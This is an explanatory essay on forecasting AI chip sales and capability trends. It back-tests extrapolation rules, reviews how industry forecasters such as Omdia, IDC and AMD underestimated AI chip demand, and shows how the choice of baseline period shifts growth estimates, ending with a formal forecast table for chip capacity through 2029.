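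The next table does this for Nvidia's sales of computing power, using the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's chip database. Each forecast starts from sales in the origin quarter and projects one year ahead. One rule uses only growth over the past year, and the other uses a log-linear fit to every quarter since the start of 2022.

| Origin | Growth, past year | Forecast ÷ actual | Growth, since 2022 | Forecast ÷ actual |
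|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 2.0x | 0.32 | 1.8x | 0.28 |
| Q3 2023 | 4.6x | 1.9 | 3.3x | 1.4 |
| Q1 2024 | 6.2x | 2.1 | 3.7x | 1.2 |
| Q3 2024 | 2.4x | 0.85 | 3.5x | 1.2 |

Neither rule could have predicted the 2023 surge, so both forecasts from the first quarter of 2023 were less than a third of actual sales. Over all four origins, the typical error is a factor of 2.1 for the past-year rule and 1.9 for the longer period. Without the first origin, these fall to 1.8 and 1.3. The past-year rule did badly because it twice applied growth from the surge to the following year.

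This is good evidence against extrapolating from a surge year, but it is little help in deciding whether to start the baseline in 2022 or after the surge. Only the last forecast origin is late enough to allow a baseline that excludes the surge. From that origin, the past-year rule gave a forecast that was 15% too low, and the longer period gave one that was 23% too high. The forecasts also overlap in time, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests.

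The test should also look as far ahead as the real forecast will. A rule that predicts next year's sales well may predict sales four years away poorly, because small errors in the growth rate compound. The data on training runs go back far enough to test four-year forecasts from many starting dates. For chip sales, a series that starts in 2022 allows hardly any such tests, so the forecaster should say that the four-year forecast rests mostly on judgement.

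### Forecasts that expected the boom to fade

Extrapolating from a surge makes forecasts too high, but many professional forecasters aimed too low in 2023 and 2024 because they expected surging growth in AI chip spending to drop quickly to ordinary levels.

According to *Omdia*, the British telecoms network UKTIN's summary of a forecast by the research firm Omdia, sales of AI chips for data centres grew from just under $10 billion in 2022 to $78 billion in the year of the forecast, apparently 2024. The firm expected sales to reach $151 billion in 2029. Annual growth would therefore fall from about 2.8x to 1.14x, with a distinct turning point in 2026.

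Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell justified this by arguing that the largest AI models had not grown since January 2021, that developers were turning to smaller models, and that models of a given size were becoming more efficient. He expected a wider range of users to make up for some of the lost demand. But his claim that the largest models had not grown makes sense only if size means the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), because GPT-4 used 68 times as much training compute as GPT-3.

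Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That was 21% more than in the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, so its revenue for the quarter to July was about $89 billion. Over those six months, Nvidia's data-centre business took in more than Omdia had expected the whole market to spend in 2029.

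The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes complete systems and networking equipment. At the October rate, that revenue would come to about $430 billion a year. Omdia's figure for 2029 would exceed Nvidia's current chip sales only if chips made up less than 35% of that revenue. The Next Platform's *The World Will Eat $2 Trillion In AI Servers* (2024) estimates that accelerators account for about half the cost of AI servers, or roughly 41% once networking is included. At 41%, Nvidia would be selling about $176 billion of accelerators a year, which is more than Omdia's 2029 figure, even though that figure also covers other makers.

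Other forecasts from the period look similar. The table uses figures from The Next Platform's *Ongoing Saga* (2024). Each forecaster defined the market differently, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the dollar amounts.

| Forecaster | Recent growth | Expected growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, data-centre GPUs | 3.7x in 2023 | 1.26x a year, 2023 to 2027 |
| Gartner, AI chips for servers | 1.5x expected in 2024 | 1.12x a year, 2024 to 2028 |
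| IDC, all chips in AI systems | 1.6x in 2023, 1.7x expected in 2024 | 1.18x a year, 2024 to 2027 |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was still growing 2.1x a year in October 2026. IDC's forecast shows how much a published growth rate depends on its first year. IDC expected sales of $193.3 billion in 2027, which is growth of 36% a year from 2022, 29% from 2023 or 18% from 2024. Someone who saw only the 36% figure might not realise that IDC expected growth to slow sharply.

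These forecasters were right not to extrapolate the surge. If Omdia had assumed growth would continue at 2.8x a year, it would have forecast a market of about $13 trillion in 2029. But they misjudged how far and how fast growth would fall.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, forecast faster growth and then raised its forecasts. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, presented them at company events, and the figures are in The Next Platform's two articles.

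| AMD's forecast | Market in 2023 | Growth a year | Final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $30 billion | about 50% | over $150 billion in 2027 |
| December 2023 | $45 billion | over 70% | over $400 billion in 2027 |
| October 2024 | $45 billion | about 60% | $500 billion in 2028 |

Between June and December 2023, AMD raised both the starting level and the growth rate in its forecast for 2027. The higher starting level multiplies the 2027 figure by 1.5, and four years of growth at 70% instead of 50% multiply it by another 1.65, so the error in the starting level mattered almost as much as the change in the growth rate. AMD had made its first estimate for 2023 in the middle of the surge, when much of that year's growth was still to come.

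The October 2024 forecast of $500 billion for 2028 is higher than the earlier forecast of $400 billion for 2027, but it may imply a lower figure for 2027. Growth of 60% a year from $45 billion leads to only about $295 billion that year. AMD might instead have kept its 2027 forecast and expected a sharp slowdown in 2028, but The Next Platform thought a lower path was more likely. A forecast for a single future year can hide such a change, so forecasters should publish the years in between.

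AMD's December 2023 forecast implies a market of about $220 billion in 2026. Over the nine months to October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue ran at about $360 billion a year. If accelerators made up three-fifths of that, Nvidia alone would match AMD's figure for the whole market. AMD's forecast may therefore have been too low as well, but it was much closer than the others. AMD had a commercial interest in a large market, which is still a reason to be cautious about its forecasts.

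*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) collects similar misses. A June 2023 forecast had the market for AI computing chips growing from $43 billion in 2023 to $125 billion in 2027. Bajarin warns that only the outcome, not a newer forecast, can prove a forecast wrong. By this standard, Omdia's figure for 2029 could still be right if spending collapsed, although its path for 2026 was clearly too low.

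Retrospectives of this kind can also distort the record, because analysts have more reason to look back at forecasts that were too low during a boom, and would find plenty that were too high after a crash. Judging a forecaster fairly requires all of their forecasts for the same quantity. Bajarin does include a more accurate forecast, made in January 2024, of total semiconductor sales. It was 2.3% too high for 2024, and actual sales in 2025 were 10.8% above it. It was still little help to anyone interested in AI chips, because the total didn't show a large shift in spending towards AI.

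### Choosing the period after seeing the result

A forecaster who tries several periods and reports only one can get a misleading result without a calculation error. In the earlier fits to chip sales by all makers, growth ranged from 2.7x to 3.9x a year depending on the starting quarter. Over four years, those rates extrapolate to a range of 53-fold to 231-fold growth. There are reasonable arguments for each starting quarter, and a forecaster can easily find an argument more convincing once they know which result it supports.

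METR (2026) shows clearly how much the choice of period can matter. In January 2026, METR updated its task-length measurements and reported doubling times for three periods, for both its original set of tasks and a new one. The last column of the table extends the rates for the new set two years from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Task length after two years |
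|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 256 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 1,600 hours |

The forecasts range from less than two to about 40 weeks of work, at 40 hours a week. Someone who expects rapid progress could correctly cite METR's figure of 89 days, and a sceptic could correctly cite its figure of 196 days.

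The trends over shorter periods also changed more when METR revised its tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Both changes made the trend since 2023 steeper, because GPT-4 comes at the start of that period and GPT-5 near the end. The trend since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept the old values for the earliest models instead of retesting them. Its stability is therefore not independent evidence that the longer period is more reliable.

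METR gives a 95% confidence interval for only some of these results, and none for the period since 2024. Readers should be most careful with the figure for that period, even though it describes the most recent progress.

The length of a period can determine whether a trend appears to go up or down. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured the quality-adjusted price of AI services with two indexes. One tracked the price per token (a short piece of text), and the other the price per completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Zhu estimated price changes within a window of several months, moved the window forward one month at a time, and joined the results.

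With a seven-month window, the price per token fell about 40% a year while the price per task rose about 60%. With a 13-month window, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. The longer window needs more data before its first result, so it left only five monthly changes for the task series, compared with about eleven for the seven-month window. Changing the window therefore also changed which months the comparison covered.

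Zhu had set a rule of using the longest window that left at least 12 index values common to both series. The rule selected seven months, but Zhu also reported the 13-month window, which gave the opposite result. There was still too little data to estimate the trend in price per task precisely, and its 95% interval ran from a fall of 36% a year to a fourfold rise. Zhu therefore treated only the existence of a gap between the two trends as established, and called its size imprecise.

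Sometimes the check shows that the starting year makes little difference to most trends. When Epoch AI tried starting years from 2017 to 2019 in its analysis of what caused growth in training compute, only the trend in chip speed changed much. The earliest start would make a four-year forecast of chip speed 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with the top five, ten and fifteen models. The growth rates stayed similar, although the number of chips explained 48% of the growth among the top five and 40% among the top ten.

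However, all three starting years in that check are close to the slowdown that Epoch AI places around 2018, so the check doesn't show what would happen with a start in 2012 or 2022. A more demanding check would include the periods that a critic would choose.

The best protection is to write down the rule for choosing the period before calculating any growth rates. Zhu registered the analysis publicly after fixing the dataset but before estimating anything, and kept a public log of later changes. For chip sales, the rule might be to start with the first quarter in which the database covers every maker and the last known level shift is over, which is the first quarter of 2024. The period would end with the last complete quarter.

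Anyone who has read Epoch AI's published growth rates already knows roughly what that rule will produce, so writing it down now offers only partial protection. It still prevents the forecaster from changing the period when new data arrive. The forecaster should also report results from other reasonable periods and say in advance what evidence would make them switch periods.

### A forecast statement for new chip capacity

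The statement below forecasts quarterly sales of AI computing power. It uses the growth rate of 2.5x a year that Epoch AI found since 2024. The high end of its range, 3.3x, is the rate since 2022. The low end, 2.2x, is the approximate growth in sales between the four quarters to mid-2025 and the four quarters to mid-2026. These figures come from different editions of the data, so the low end is especially uncertain.

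The starting level of 3.9 million H100e comes from the January 2026 edition, and a forecaster with a newer edition should replace it with the latest complete quarter. Starting instead from the estimated 20 million H100e sold in the year to mid-2026, dated to the midpoint of those twelve months, lowers the 2029 forecast only slightly, from about 150 million to 140 million.

Nvidia's latest results support the central growth rate for now. Its data-centre revenue grew 2.1x in a year, and if a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, its sales of computing power grew about 2.7x.

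| Item | Forecast statement, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quantity | New capacity, in H100e sold per calendar quarter worldwide |
| Series | Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database, median estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei |
| Baseline period | First quarter of 2024 to the latest quarter in Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis |
| Growth factor | 2.5x a year |
| Excluded years | 2022 and 2023, because the database does not yet cover every maker and sales stayed at a higher level after the 2023 surge |
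| Starting level | 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Central forecast | 24 million H100e in the third quarter of 2027 and 150 million in the third quarter of 2029 |
| Range across periods | 19 to 42 million in 2027 and 90 to 460 million in 2029, from growth of 2.2x and 3.3x a year |
| Risks outside the range | Limits on financing, chip production or power, a fall in demand, or another surge |
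| Reasons to change the period | Sales below 8.6 million or above 12.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, or a data revision that moves growth since 2024 outside 2.2x to 3.3x |
| Review date | 31 March 2027, then every six months |
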